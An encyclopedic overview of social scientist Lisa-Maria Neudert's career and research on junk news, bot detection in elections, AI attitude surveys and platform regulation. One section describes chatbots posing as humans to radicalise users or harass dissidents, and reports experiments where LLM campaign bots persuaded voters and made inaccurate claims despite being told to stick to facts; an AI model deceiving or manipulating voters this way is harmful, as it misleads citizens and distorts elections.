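# Lisa-Maria Neudert: career and research on online propaganda, AI and platform regulation

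## Education, posts and collaborators

Lisa-Maria Neudert is a German social scientist who studies political manipulation on social media and how states try to regulate technology companies. She came to the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford, as a master's student in 2016/17. She stayed on as a researcher, co-founded a company that grew out of the university, and passed her doctoral examination in 2025. She did much of her work at the Computational Propaganda Project, an Oxford research group later renamed the Programme on Democracy and Technology (DemTech).

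### Basic terms

Computational propaganda is the use of algorithms, automation and large data sets to manipulate public opinion. Many kinds of political actors practise it, including governments. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute study state-backed "cyber troops", the reach of state-sponsored media and foreign influence operations. They also study how technology companies reward and amplify problematic content, and how these companies react when governments try to regulate them.

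One tool of such propaganda is the social bot, a social media account run wholly or partly by software. *Philip N. Howard*, a profile of the research group's director by the Oxford elections commission OxTEC, lists three uses for bots: steering conversations, spreading misinformation, and making an opinion look more common than it is. The last is probably the least obvious to ordinary users, who can mistake a few people with enough automated accounts for a large group.

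"Junk news" is the Oxford group's term for sources that present misleading, extreme or fabricated political content as news. The term applies to the source, so not every story on a junk news site need be false. In August 2020 the Oxford Internet Institute and Oxford Information Labs reported that more than 60% of junk news sites used one of the major advertising platforms to make money from their visitors.

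In her doctoral thesis, *A Decade of Regulating Tech Giants*, Neudert (2025) defines a platform as a networked system that brings different kinds of users together and lets them interact or trade. Usually a for-profit company builds the technology and sets the rules. The definition covers online marketplaces and apps for casual work, but the thesis concentrates on very large social media and search companies because safety laws mainly target them. Platforms appear in the election studies mainly as places where bots and junk news circulate, and become the main subject in the later work on regulation.

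### Munich, Washington, Singapore and Milan

Neudert took a bachelor's degree in communication science at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich. *Lisa-Maria Neudert*, a profile from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), adds management and economics to the subjects of the degree. WAN-IFRA's *Lisa-Maria Neudert*, a speaker's biography from an association of news publishers, mentions her work in radio and broadcast news journalism for the German public broadcaster ARD, communication consulting for the insurer Allianz in Singapore, and marketing for Coca-Cola and the advertising agency BBDO. The biography doesn't say when she held these jobs or for how long.

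Neudert attended Georgetown University in Washington DC on a Fulbright scholarship. There she completed the Landegger Program in International Business Diplomacy at the school of foreign service, according to the IPIE. When she later recruited American policymakers for her doctoral interviews, she writes, having been a Fulbright student at Georgetown helped her get into Washington policy circles, where many people have ties to the university.

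Profiles of Neudert differ on what she did in Singapore. The Oxford Internet Institute says she studied at the National University of Singapore, and several other institutional profiles repeat the sentence almost word for word, which suggests that they all come from one text. The IPIE and WAN-IFRA instead say she did research there and at the SDA Bocconi School of Management in Milan. She may well have both studied and done research in Singapore, since visiting students often take on research work, but the profiles do not confirm this. She was in Singapore and at Georgetown before Oxford, according to *Lisa-Maria Neudert*, her profile at the DemTech research group.

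### The Oxford research group

Neudert's Oxford master's degree was in Social Science of the Internet. When she arrived, the Oxford Internet Institute had just hired Philip Howard, who would shape much of her career. He became professor of internet studies there in July 2016 and director of research that September, according to the institute's *Professor Philip Howard*. Neudert dates the turn towards regulating platforms to the same year, when foreign interference in the US presidential election began a series of scandals that drew governments' attention to the companies.

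After her master's, Neudert began a part-time doctorate (DPhil) at Oxford and took a full-time job in Howard's group. In her acknowledgements she compares the experience to "an off-grid excursion through the woods". She worked in the group as a researcher and research manager, and was co-principal investigator for its work on Europe. According to her DemTech profile, the philanthropic fund Civitates supported that work, and she has presented her findings to the European Commission, to the Council of Europe and at the World Economic Forum's Davos meeting.

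DemTech is the later name of the Computational Propaganda Project. The name seems to have changed around 2020. DemTech describes a grant from that year under the new name, with the old one, "Comprop", in brackets. Profiles of Neudert from those years use either name, so readers may wrongly think she changed jobs.

Alongside this work she was secretary to two Oxford commissions. The first was the Oxford Technology and Elections Commission (OxTEC), which Howard set up while he was director of the institute, a post he held from March 2018 to March 2021. The second was the Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance, which dealt with governments' use of artificial intelligence. That commission's *Lisa-Maria Neudert* also lists her as project lead. She and Howard wrote a short report for each commission, one in 2019 on political campaigning in the United Kingdom and one in 2020 on principles for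 AI in government.

She also wrote for a wider public in these years, with commentary in *The Guardian*, *MIT Technology Review* and *TechCrunch*.

### The people she worked with

Howard has often worked with Neudert, co-writing election studies and commission reports, and was one of her two doctoral supervisors. He has a doctorate in sociology, works on technology and public policy, and directs DemTech. He wrote *Lie Machines* (2020), about troll armies, junk news and the political operatives behind them. He is also co-founder and president of the IPIE, according to IPIE's *Philip Howard*.

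The other supervisor was Helen Margetts, a political scientist who specialises in digital government and directed the institute from 2011 to 2018. Howard studies propaganda and the information environment, and Margetts studies how digital technology affects the state, so their fields match the two halves of Neudert's work fairly well.

Weizenbaum Institut's *Lisa-Maria Neudert* lists three journal articles on elections, and Howard and Bence Kollanyi co-wrote all three with her. Neudert led the 2019 article on political news and automation in three European elections. Samantha Bradshaw led its American counterpart, on social media from 2016 to 2018. Nahema Marchal led the 2021 study of images shared on Twitter during the 2019 European Parliament campaign. Bradshaw and Neudert also wrote a working paper for the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation, on how civil society organisations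 respond to disinformation.

The election findings are the work of a team whose first author changes from paper to paper, so it would be wrong to credit them to Neudert alone. Her work on regulation is more her own. The Weizenbaum list gives her as the only author of a 2020 article in *The Political Quarterly* on regulating digital campaigning, and she was also the only author of the two journal articles that became the British and German chapters of her thesis. Her work on AI falls between the two. She wrote the reports with Howard, and Aleksi Knuutila joined them for a study of public attitudes to AI that used data from 142 countries.

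### Berlin fellowships and the start of fieldwork

From 1 March to 31 May 2021, Neudert was a research fellow at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, in a research group on democracy and digitalisation. She began the interviews for her thesis during the fellowship. Oxford's research ethics committee approved the project that March, and her British interviews ran from 26 March to 16 December. She had planned to meet people face to face and observe them at work, but because of the pandemic she carried out every interview by video call, even after travel became possible again.

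The thesis gives a slightly different list of fellowships. In the acknowledgements, Neudert thanks the Wissenschaftszentrum Berlin für Sozialforschung (WZB), a social science research centre, the Global Public Policy Institute, and Atlantik-Brücke, an association for German-American relations. She does not mention the Weizenbaum Institute, which in turn does not mention the WZB, so it is unclear whether the two names refer to one fellowship or two. Her author biography in Internet Policy Review, the journal that published her British case study, adds a fellowship with the Transatlantic Digital Debates. The sources give no dates for these other fellowships.

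### Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence

Neudert and Howard co-founded Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence, a University of Oxford spin-off. According to the IPIE, she was also its chief operating officer. This was her only known post outside a university or research institute after she joined the Oxford group.

The evidence for the founding date is thin. The Org, a website that publishes company organisation charts, lists Howard as founder and chief executive of "PATTRN.AI" since April 2021, which would place the company's beginnings in the middle of Neudert's Weizenbaum fellowship. This fits the order of events in the thesis, where Neudert describes herself as a full-time researcher at DemTech and "later on" as co-founder of a spin-off. But April 2021 is a third-party site's date for Howard's job, and the company may have been legally registered earlier or later.

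Pattrn's founders, Neudert and Howard, each describe its work briefly. Neudert says in her thesis, without naming the company, that it focused on technology safety. Howard writes in his Oxford Internet Institute profile that he does "strategic advising for public agencies" through it. Together, the descriptions suggest a consultancy for the public sector, but neither mentions a client or a product. It is hard to tell from them how large the business was or how much of Neudert's time it took.

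It is also unclear whether the company was still trading in 2026. Howard's profile is undated, but he uses the present tense and refers to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government created in February 2023. The biography on The Org mentions a post he took up in January 2024 and still lists him as Pattrn's chief executive, so the company was probably active into 2024.

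### Money and closeness to the field

Neudert received scholarships from Fulbright, the German Academic Exchange Service and the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to Germany's liberal Free Democrats. The Ford Foundation and her Oxford college, Balliol, supported her work through DemTech. She also thanks the Civitates fund for its support.

The Oxford Martin School also awarded DemTech £99,468 for 2021–2022. In 2020 Craig Newmark Philanthropies gave it core support for work on the United States, which involved tracking influence campaigns through that year's election, building the capacity to detect deepfakes, and advising officials, newsrooms and civil society groups. None of these funders is a platform company, which matters for a group that studies platforms. However, some of the money still has ties to the industry, since Newmark founded the classified advertising site Craigslist.

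In her doctoral thesis, Neudert calls herself an insider in the world she studied. During her doctorate she briefed senior officials in Germany, Britain, the United States and the European Union and gave expert testimony to parliamentary committees. This made it easier to reach people to interview. Jens Zimmermann, a member of the German parliament who helped shape the country's platform law, told her he had agreed to an interview because she had earlier accepted his invitation to testify before a committee he chaired.

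She acknowledges that her professional affiliations raised possible conflicts of interest, and that she risked leaning too heavily on contacts she already trusted. Her precautions included disclosing her outside appointments to the institute, checking interviews against documents, and seeking out people by cold email and across political divides. These sensible measures deal mostly with her relations to the people she interviewed. Her relation to Howard was unusually close. He directed the programme that employed her, supervised her doctorate, wrote papers with her and founded a company with her. But Margetts shared the supervision, and three other Oxford professors assessed the project at intermediate stages.

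### The doctorate and the latest known posts

On 6 November 2025, the Oxford Internet Institute announced that Neudert had recently passed her doctoral oral examination. Her thesis, *A decade of regulating tech giants*, compares how Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States regulated platforms between 2016 and 2025. Oxford's online archive lists its deposit date as 15 May 2026.

Neudert had moved to Berlin by the time she finished her thesis, but she still described the Oxford Internet Institute as her academic home. The public record of her career ends with the deposit of the thesis, and the latest posts it lists are at Oxford and Pattrn.

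## Measuring junk news and automated accounts in elections

Between 2016 and 2019 the Oxford group studied elections by collecting public Twitter posts during the campaigns. The researchers counted how many shared links led to junk news, and how many tweets came from accounts that posted so often that software was probably involved. Neudert worked on such studies of elections in Germany, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, and of European Parliament elections. The group first published many of the results as "data memos", short papers released quickly and without peer review.

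### Collecting tweets and sorting links

The team began each study with a list of hashtags for the election, the parties and the main candidates. A program then recorded tweets with those hashtags from Twitter's Streaming API, a free live feed of public tweets. The feed supplied at most 1% of all public tweets at any moment, and Twitter did not disclose how it chose them. The program missed tweets about the election that didn't use a listed hashtag, and it included tweets that used one but were about something else. The data also didn't show which users were eligible to vote. The titles of the German memos refer to what "German voters" were sharing, but anyone in the world could use a German election hashtag.

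Next the researchers selected the tweets that contained a link. They dropped links to other tweets, which Twitter adds automatically when one user quotes another, and kept only the first link in each remaining tweet. Coders then classified the website behind the link, and software applied their decision to every other link to the same site. In *Sourcing and Automation of Political News and Information over Social Media*, Bradshaw, Howard and colleagues (2019) used this method to sort about 2.9 million links from American political debates after labelling 710 web sources by hand.

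The researchers preferred to judge whole sites rather than individual stories because junk news sites often mix genuine news agency reports with their own material to look legitimate. This method misclassifies some stories, since it counts a true story on a junk news site as junk news and a false story in a major newspaper as professional news.

### What made a source junk news

In the American study a site had to meet at least three of five criteria:

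- Professionalism: the site gives no clear information about its authors, editors and owners, and does not correct stories that fact-checkers have refuted.
- Style: it uses emotive language, personal attacks, misleading headlines and similar propaganda techniques. Coders read at least five front-page stories and looked for these techniques in three of them.
- Credibility: it relies on false information or conspiracy theories and does not check its sources.
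- Bias: it is heavily one-sided and presents opinion as news.
- Counterfeit: it imitates the look of established news. The *Denver Guardian*, for example, posed as a local paper like the real *Denver Post*.

The coders did not class a source as junk news for bias alone. They found some bias at Fox News and the Huffington Post but excluded both because the two outlets generally kept to journalistic standards.

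The label still involves judgement. Bradshaw and colleagues report that agreement between coders scored 0.89 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This high score means that trained people could apply the rules consistently, but it doesn't show that the rules put the cutoff in the right place. A threshold of two or four criteria would have given different totals, and the coders relied on outside rating sites to judge bias, so those sites' opinions affected the results.

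The German memos of 2017 used an earlier, looser description of junk news, with no fixed number of criteria. They described it partly as coming from organisations that do not employ professional journalists. Yet one of the most shared junk news sources in both memos was *Junge Freiheit*, a right-wing weekly newspaper, which seems much harder to classify this way than an anonymous blog.

### The German parliamentary election of 2017

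Neudert, Kollanyi and Howard (2017) applied the method to the campaign for the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, in *Junk News and Bots during the German Parliamentary Election*. They published the memo on 19 September, five days before the vote.

From 1 to 10 September they collected 984,713 tweets by 149,573 users. Hashtags for the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) appeared in 30.1% of the tweets, a share well above the party's support among voters. Hashtags for Chancellor Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party appeared in 18.2%, and those for the Social Democrats in 8.9%.

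The tweets contained 115,563 links, of which 11,646 remained for analysis. The team had already classified many German sites for an earlier memo, and that list covered 88.9% of the links. Three German-speaking coders, who had to pass a test first, worked on a sample of the rest. In the final count 4,679 links led to professional news, 1,226 to parties, government bodies and experts, and 1,055 to junk news. Only 130 led to known Russian outlets. The others went to civic groups, jokes, social media pages, non-political sites and pages that coders could not open or read. (In the text of the memo, parties, government and experts make up 7.4% of the links. The counts give 10.5%.)

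The size of the junk news problem looks different depending on which links are counted. The 1,055 junk news links made up 9.1% of all links, 11.5% of links with political content, and 18.4% of professional and junk news links combined. The memo's headline result, four professional news links for every junk news link, counts only those two kinds of source.

In *Resilienz von Demokratien im digitalen Zeitalter im Kontext der Europawahl*, an April 2019 statement to a Bundestag committee, Neudert (2019) said that junk news made up around 20% of the political content shared on social media during the campaign. That figure was too high, since the memo gives 11.5% for political content and covers only Twitter. The 20% figure is close to the share of junk news among news links alone.

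The counts also don't measure how the links affected people's opinions. People sometimes share an article to mock it, and many links go unread. Neudert told the committee that it was hard to show how many Germans had seen manipulative content, let alone changed their vote because of it. She said only the platforms had the data to find out.

### Fifty tweets a day

The researchers classed an account as probably automated if it averaged at least 50 tweets a day on one of the chosen hashtags, which in the Bundestag study meant 500 tweets in ten days. Neudert and colleagues found 92 such accounts. Together they produced 73,012 tweets, or 7.4% of the total, at an average of about 79 a day each. They posted 15.0% of the tweets with AfD hashtags, but 7.3% of those about the Christian Democrats and 7.6% of those about the Social Democrats.

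The team concluded that most of the bots worked in the AfD's favour. The hashtags can't establish this, because a party's opponents use them too. Neudert, Kollanyi and Howard (2017) had themselves warned a few months earlier, in *Junk News and Bots during the German Federal Presidency Election*, that using an AfD hashtag reveals little about a user's politics. They also acknowledged that their test misses bots that post less often.

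The opposite error, counting people who tweet often as bots, drew the sharpest criticism. Florian Gallwitz, a computer scientist at the Technische Hochschule Nürnberg, objected that countless people easily exceed 50 tweets a day, such as the member of parliament Johannes Kahrs and the meteorologist Jörg Kachelmann. He made the objection in *Stellungnahme zum Themenkomplex „Social Bots“* (2020), a submission to a German parliamentary inquiry on AI. He also complained that researchers called every account above 50 tweets a day a bot without looking at it, published no raw data and hardly ever named the accounts.

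Bradshaw and colleagues had defended the threshold by noting that they had found very few human users who averaged more than 49.5 tweets a day on the chosen political hashtags. They also said that more complex machine-learning methods flagged similar numbers of accounts.

The first defence partly addresses Gallwitz's criticism. The Oxford test counts only tweets with the selected hashtags, so a politician who posts 60 times a day on many subjects would not necessarily exceed the threshold. But the researchers did not say how many people they had found above the threshold, so readers can't check how rare such people were.

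The second defence, agreement with machine-learning tools, looks weaker because those tools may be unreliable. Gallwitz did part of his research with Michael Kreil, a data journalist who had publicly criticised bot studies since December 2017. They tried to repeat another group's study of the followers of German parties, using Botometer, a detection program from Indiana University. Botometer labelled 270,000 of 520,000 accounts as bots. When they checked a representative sample of 109 of these by hand, none looked automated.

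Gallwitz went much further and concluded that social bots did not exist on Twitter. His claim depends on defining a social bot narrowly, as a program that poses as a person, interacts automatically with other users and tries to manipulate them. This definition excludes a campaigner who uses software to schedule hundreds of posts, whom the Oxford researchers meant to include. He accepted that many spam accounts selling pornography or cryptocurrency were probably automated. More than a year of searching without success is a good reason to doubt that social bots existed, but it doesn't prove that they didn't. He also argued that chatbots could not hold a sensible political conversation, which was fair in early 2020 but is no longer true.

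In her 2019 statement to the Bundestag committee, Neudert said that public data made it almost impossible to know for certain whether bots had influenced a debate. She said that even the leading detection systems produced false positives, and she warned against popular reports of bot activity with undisclosed methods. For this reason, her group used the term "amplifier accounts" to cover automated accounts, partly automated accounts and very active people.

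The new name describes the accounts more accurately, but the measurement stayed the same. The 7.4% is best read as the share of tweets from unusually busy accounts, an unknown number of which used automation.

### Germany compared with other countries

The group had already tried the method on the election of Germany's federal president in February 2017. A special assembly chooses the president, so hardly anyone tweeting about the election had a vote in it. Over three days, Neudert and colleagues collected 121,582 tweets from 36,541 users and again found about four links to professional news for each link to junk news. Small numbers could make the percentages misleading. High-frequency accounts wrote 160 tweets about one minor candidate, Alexander Hold, or 15% of the tweets about him, but a single account wrote 150 of them.

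Neudert also wrote the German part of the project's series on individual countries. *Computational Propaganda in Germany* (Neudert, 2017) covers bots, then misinformation and junk news, and finally political, commercial and social responses. For the book version, *Germany* (Neudert, 2018), she combined Twitter data with interviews of bot developers, policymakers, cyberwarfare specialists, social media moderators and victims of automated attacks. Such people can explain how automated accounts operate and what it is like to be targeted by them, which tweet counts don't show.

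In their September memo, Neudert and colleagues compared the German results with those from other votes. The news columns below show percentages of links with political content, and the column for high-frequency accounts shows the percentage of tweets that came from them.

| Sample | Professional news | Junk news | High-frequency accounts | Professional links per junk link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
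| US (Michigan), November 2016 | 33.5 | 33.8 | not given | 1 |
| France, March 2017 | 57.0 | 5.1 | 7.2 | 11.2 |
| France, April 2017 | 49.4 | 7.6 | 16.4 | 6.5 |
| UK, early May 2017 | 53.4 | 12.6 | 12.3 | 4.2 |
| UK, May–June 2017 | 53.6 | 11.4 | 16.5 | 4.7 |
| Germany, February 2017 | 55.3 | 12.5 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| Germany, September 2017 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 7.4 | 4.4 |

The gap between Michigan and Europe is too large to be explained by small differences in method. The smaller gaps are harder to interpret, particularly those for high-frequency accounts. The French sample from April covers three days, and an enthusiastic supporter can post 50 tweets a day more easily for three days than for ten.

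The rise in Germany from 5.7% to 7.4% also seems to mix two measures. The February figure matches the share among tweets with candidate and party hashtags, while the September figure is a share of all tweets. February's share of all tweets was 4.9%, so the increase was larger than reported.

Two years later, Neudert, Howard and Kollanyi (2019) published a peer-reviewed comparison, *Sourcing and Automation of Political News and Information During Three European Elections*, which analysed more than 4 million tweets from campaigns in France, the United Kingdom and Germany. They found that users in Europe shared substantial amounts of junk news, though the amounts and kinds varied, and that amplifier accounts drove low to medium levels of traffic. Professional news remained widely shared, but parties and government agencies were declining as sources. "Substantial" covers a wide range, since junk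 news in the memos made up about 5% of political links in the first French sample and more than twice that in Britain and Germany.

### The United States, 2016 to 2018

For the American study, Bradshaw and colleagues collected 19.53 million tweets around the November 2016 presidential election and 2.26 million around President Trump's State of the Union address in January 2018. They reported that the tweets contained equal amounts of junk news and professional news in 2016, and that the balance had shifted toward professional news by 2018.

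The one-to-one ratio compares professional news, which accounted for 22.1% of links in 2016, with a wider category of "divisive and conspiracy sources", which accounted for 24.1% and included WikiLeaks and Russian outlets. Junk news sites alone accounted for 17.4% of links in 2016 and 18.1% in 2018, so their share did not fall. The ratio improved because links to WikiLeaks disappeared and the share of professional news grew to 30.0%.

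Amplifier accounts seemed to decline much more sharply. In 2016 the researchers counted 4,165 of them, which wrote 3.49 million tweets, about 18% of the total. These accounts posted more than a quarter of the links to divisive and conspiracy sources, but only about 15% of those to professional news. In 2018 the researchers counted only 15, which produced 0.3% of the traffic, and most of them advertised goods and services. The researchers suggested that Twitter's measures against fake accounts might have helped.

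Perhaps they did, but the 2018 sample covered a speech rather than an election. Nearly three quarters of its links to professional news date from the day of the address. To average 50 tweets a day over that week, an account would have had to post heavily about the speech before many people were discussing it, or post several hundred times on one day. The test was therefore bound to catch fewer accounts, whatever Twitter had done.

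The researchers cautioned that it is difficult to know how much people learn about politics on social media, or how to model a tweet's effect on turnout or voting decisions.

### The European Parliament election of 2019

For the European election of May 2019, the group worked in seven languages and added Facebook to its analysis. For *Junk News During the EU Parliamentary Elections*, Marchal, Kollanyi and colleagues (2019) collected 584,062 tweets between 5 and 20 April. Two coders classified each source that users had shared at least five times.

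Junk news accounted for 3.6% of the Twitter links. The share was 1.4% in English and 2.8% in German, but 21.0% in Polish, where users shared more junk news than professional news. The Polish sample was one of the two smallest. Known Russian sites rarely appeared, and most junk news came from domestic outlets.

The researchers compared the five most popular junk news outlets in each language with the five most popular professional ones on Facebook. In five of the seven languages, the average junk news story drew more likes, comments and shares. They reported up to four times as many interactions, but their German averages, 1,973 for junk news and 315 for professional news, differ by a factor of more than six. Junk news publishers had a few very successful stories but a much smaller total audience than professional outlets. Users shared articles from *The Guardian* 3.4 million times in a month,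 about sixteen times as often as articles from the leading junk news sites combined.

Both findings are true, but the figures for single stories make more striking headlines. Euronews (2019) reported the fourfold advantage and called the findings "an ominous sign for politicians" worried about the far right. Neudert herself sometimes spoke in broad terms. *Junk news as a tool to manipulate public opinion*, a page by Civitates, one of the project's funders, quotes her as saying that junk news "is widely used to manipulate public opinion" in Europe. In the 2019 figures, junk news made up a small share of links in most languages, and these figures can't show whether the publishers manipulated anyone.

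Just before the memo appeared, Neudert described some early trends in an interview with Fóti (2019), in *A scientist's opinion*. She said that junk news sources in every country were discussing immigration and that some were promoting leaving the EU. The finished analysis supported the first trend more strongly than the second. Of the 20 most successful junk news stories on Facebook, nine mentioned Muslims or Islam and seven mentioned migration, but only four expressed hostility to the EU or mentioned its leaders and parties.

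### Images on Twitter

Counting links misses pictures, which can spread a political message without linking to any website. In *Investigating Visual Content Shared over Twitter during the 2019 EU Parliamentary Election*, Marchal, Neudert and colleagues (2021) therefore studied images from the last two weeks of the European campaign. From 3.6 million tweets, they drew two random samples, with 596 usable images from the general conversation about the election and 501 from tweets with hashtags about leaving the EU. They coded each image by format (such as photograph or poster), purpose and theme.

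Official campaign material was the largest purpose category in both samples, at 18.8% in the general conversation and 26.1% in the one about leaving. Hostility to the EU appeared in 3.5% of the general images, about half as many as supported it, and in 41.9% of the images in the sample about leaving. Extremist images were rare in both, at 1.2% and 4.2%.

The 41.9% is unsurprising, since the researchers had chosen hashtags about leaving the EU. The conversation about leaving also included only 3,164 tweets with images, compared with 256,204 in the general conversation. More interestingly, jokes, cartoons and memes made up 19.6% of the images about leaving, twice their share in the general conversation. About half of these humorous images were hostile to the EU, and a third attacked political or economic elites.

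Marchal and colleagues took this as support for earlier research that describes online humour as a route into extremism. Their data show only that people put such messages into jokes. Researchers would have to follow users over time to find out whether the jokes changed anyone's views. This study instead sampled images by topic, so it could not even distinguish those posted by parties from those posted by private citizens.

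## Chatbots in campaigns, public fear of AI, and AI in government

The bots in the Oxford election studies mostly repeated and amplified messages. In August 2018 Neudert predicted that propagandists would soon have bots that could hold a conversation. Two years later she turned to what the public thought of AI and how governments should use it.

### The 2018 forecast

In *Future elections may be swayed by intelligent, weaponized chatbots*, an article for *MIT Technology Review*, Neudert (2018) predicted that within a few years bots might look for susceptible users and contact them over private chat channels. The bots would pose as people, tailor propaganda to each user with data about them, argue back, and point them towards extremist views. She also expected bots to target influential people and political dissidents by harassing them with hate speech and spam, or by reporting their accounts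 for abuse to get them closed.

She argued that existing bots were weak because they relied on sheer numbers, and platforms and users were getting better at spotting them. Meanwhile, companies such as Google and Amazon were improving language software for digital assistants and customer service. They let outside developers send speech and text to their systems, learned from those conversations, and released open-source versions of their algorithms. Propagandists could use the same tools and could afford them, since by her figures parties and governments had spent more than half a billion dollars on social media manipulation since 2010.

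Most bots at the time answered keywords with stock phrases, and Neudert thought there was "still a long way to go" before one could pass for a person in a private conversation. The Taipei Times (2018), which quoted her forecast that November, also said chatbots could not stay coherent across a range of subjects.

### How the forecast has held up

She was right about the technology. For *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, researchers had a language model answer audience questions in the style of guests on the BBC programme *Question Time*. A representative sample of 948 Britons rated the imitations as more authentic than the guests' real answers. The participants judged single answers, which are easier to fake than a long private chat, but current models can hold long conversations too.

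Chatbots can also change political views. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes experiments by David Rand and colleagues around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot that campaigned for one of them. The conversations slightly strengthened the views of people who already preferred the chatbot's candidate and had a stronger effect on those who opposed that candidate.

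Tailoring messages to individuals seems to matter less than Neudert expected. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that in related experiments, the most persuasive bots gave the most information, and also the most misinformation, and did not need to cater to a person's individual beliefs. A propagandist may therefore not need anyone's personal data. In Rand's election experiments, bots for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although the researchers had told the models to stick to facts.

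It is less clear that chatbots persuade better than people do. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on immigration in which all four chatbots moved opinion more than a human advocate did. But the advocate appeared in a video of 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots answered participants in real time. A canvasser who could argue back might have done much better.

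Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured actions as well as opinions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some participants talked to a chatbot that urged them to sign a real petition, which meant entering their name and email address on a separate website. After about seven minutes of conversation, they were more likely to sign than people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

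Chatbots changed opinions most when they supplied information about the issue, but this was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, although it still added 16.2 points. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Campaigns might therefore gain more by using chatbots to mobilise supporters than to convert opponents, a use quite different from the radicalising bots that Neudert described.

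These experiments also leave out the hardest part of her scenario, in which a bot finds a stranger and gets them to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and they think getting people to engage may be the main obstacle to this kind of persuasion. Rand's experiments don't test disguised bots either, because participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

A chatbot that passed for human might be slightly more persuasive, because people wouldn't suspect it of being a politically biased AI model. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. Telling people that the model was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28%, so most of the effect remained.

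Evidence from real elections is more reassuring. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* reviews the elections of 2023 and 2024, when nearly half the world's population could vote, and disputes the widespread predictions of AI-driven manipulation. Those predictions were largely about deepfakes and targeted advertising, though, and covert private conversations would be much harder to detect. The Oxford group's method of counting public tweets would have missed them. So it remains unknown whether anyone has used chatbots in the way Neudert described on a scale that mattered.

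Propagandists may also find it easier to influence the chatbots that voters already consult than to approach voters directly. A European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) briefing on generative AI and information manipulation lists chatbots' vulnerability to manipulation among the problems.

Neudert's later comments on generative AI are mainly about the companies that make it. In the conclusion to her thesis, she notes that many of the new systems come from the same few technology giants that run the platforms. She warns that, without effective regulation, those companies, rather than a state, might win the AI race between the United States and China.

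### Attitudes to AI in 142 countries

In *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (October 2020), Neudert, Knuutila and Howard compared how people around the world expected AI to affect them. Their data came from the 2019 World Risk Poll by the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, and the polling company Gallup. Interviewers questioned 154,195 people aged 15 and over, by telephone or in person, between May 2019 and January 2020.

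Pollsters asked respondents whether "machines or robots that can think and make decisions ..." would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. The table gives the answers in percent.

| Region | Mostly help | Mostly harm | Neither | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 59 | 11 | 12 | 18 |
| North America | 41 | 47 | 12 | 0 |
| Africa | 41 | 31 | 16 | 12 |
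| Europe | 38 | 43 | 15 | 5 |
| Middle East | 38 | 33 | 19 | 10 |
| Southeast Asia | 37 | 25 | 21 | 17 |
| Central Asia | 36 | 34 | 17 | 13 |
| South Asia | 31 | 33 | 17 | 19 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 26 | 49 | 19 | 6 |

The East Asian result largely reflects opinion in China, because the team weighted countries by population. In China, 59% expected AI to mostly help and 9% expected harm. The authors wrote that people in South and East Asia were much more likely to see benefits, but South Asians were almost evenly divided in their figures. They also concluded that people are concerned about AI globally, although more respondents worldwide expected help (40%) than harm (30%).

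Expectations also differed by occupation. Among executives and officials, 47% thought AI would mostly help, compared with 35% of construction and manufacturing workers. The threat of automation may explain some of this gap, and the authors point to these industries' long history of it. The comparison also pools all countries, so some of the gap may reflect where people in each occupation live. Farmers, for instance, were the group least likely to expect harm, perhaps partly because so many of them live in Asia and Africa.

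Response rates also ranged from 6% in North America to 80% in Middle and Western Africa. Weighting can correct for a sample with too few young people or too many women, but it can't show whether the many North Americans who declined felt differently about AI from those who took part.

The larger problem is the authors' conclusion that public agencies in many countries would struggle to convince voters that machine learning was worth the investment. The survey question did not mention government, and someone who worries about thinking robots may be happy for a hospital to use software that reads scans. The answers reflect general feelings about a technology that many respondents had probably not knowingly used by 2019.

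Survey wording can considerably change how people say they feel about AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) compares the poll with a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in the Americas, Europe and Asia, where 53% of respondents said AI had been mostly good for society and 22% said mostly bad. Pew asked about AI's past effects and covered fewer countries than the poll did. GovAI's research overview, *What does the public think about AI*, likewise warns that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing.

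Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed people in 25 countries on whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. The median shares across countries were 34% more concerned, 16% more excited and 42% equally concerned and excited. About half of Americans were more concerned, compared with only 16% of South Koreans, so the contrast between North America and East Asia seems to have lasted. The two surveys can't show whether fear has grown since 2019, because Pew let people choose both feelings at once and did not ask them to predict anything.

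In December 2020 the Oxford Internet Institute announced that its researchers had found disinformation to be the biggest concern of internet and social media users worldwide. The ranking covered only worries about being online, so it does not show that people feared disinformation more than AI. Worry is also a poor measure of how much disinformation people see, since junk news made up only a small share of the Twitter links in the Oxford researchers' 2019 European election study.

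### The Oxford commission and its four principles

The University of Oxford launched the Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance in July 2020, as governments were rushing to build Covid-19 contact-tracing apps. It was meant to advise world leaders on using AI in public administration, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New commission to address AI and good governance in public policy*. Howard chaired it and Neudert was its secretary. The ten commissioners included the computer scientist Wendy Hall, the former European commissioner Julian King, and Rumman Chowdhury, who was working on AI ethics at Twitter when the commission finished in 2021.

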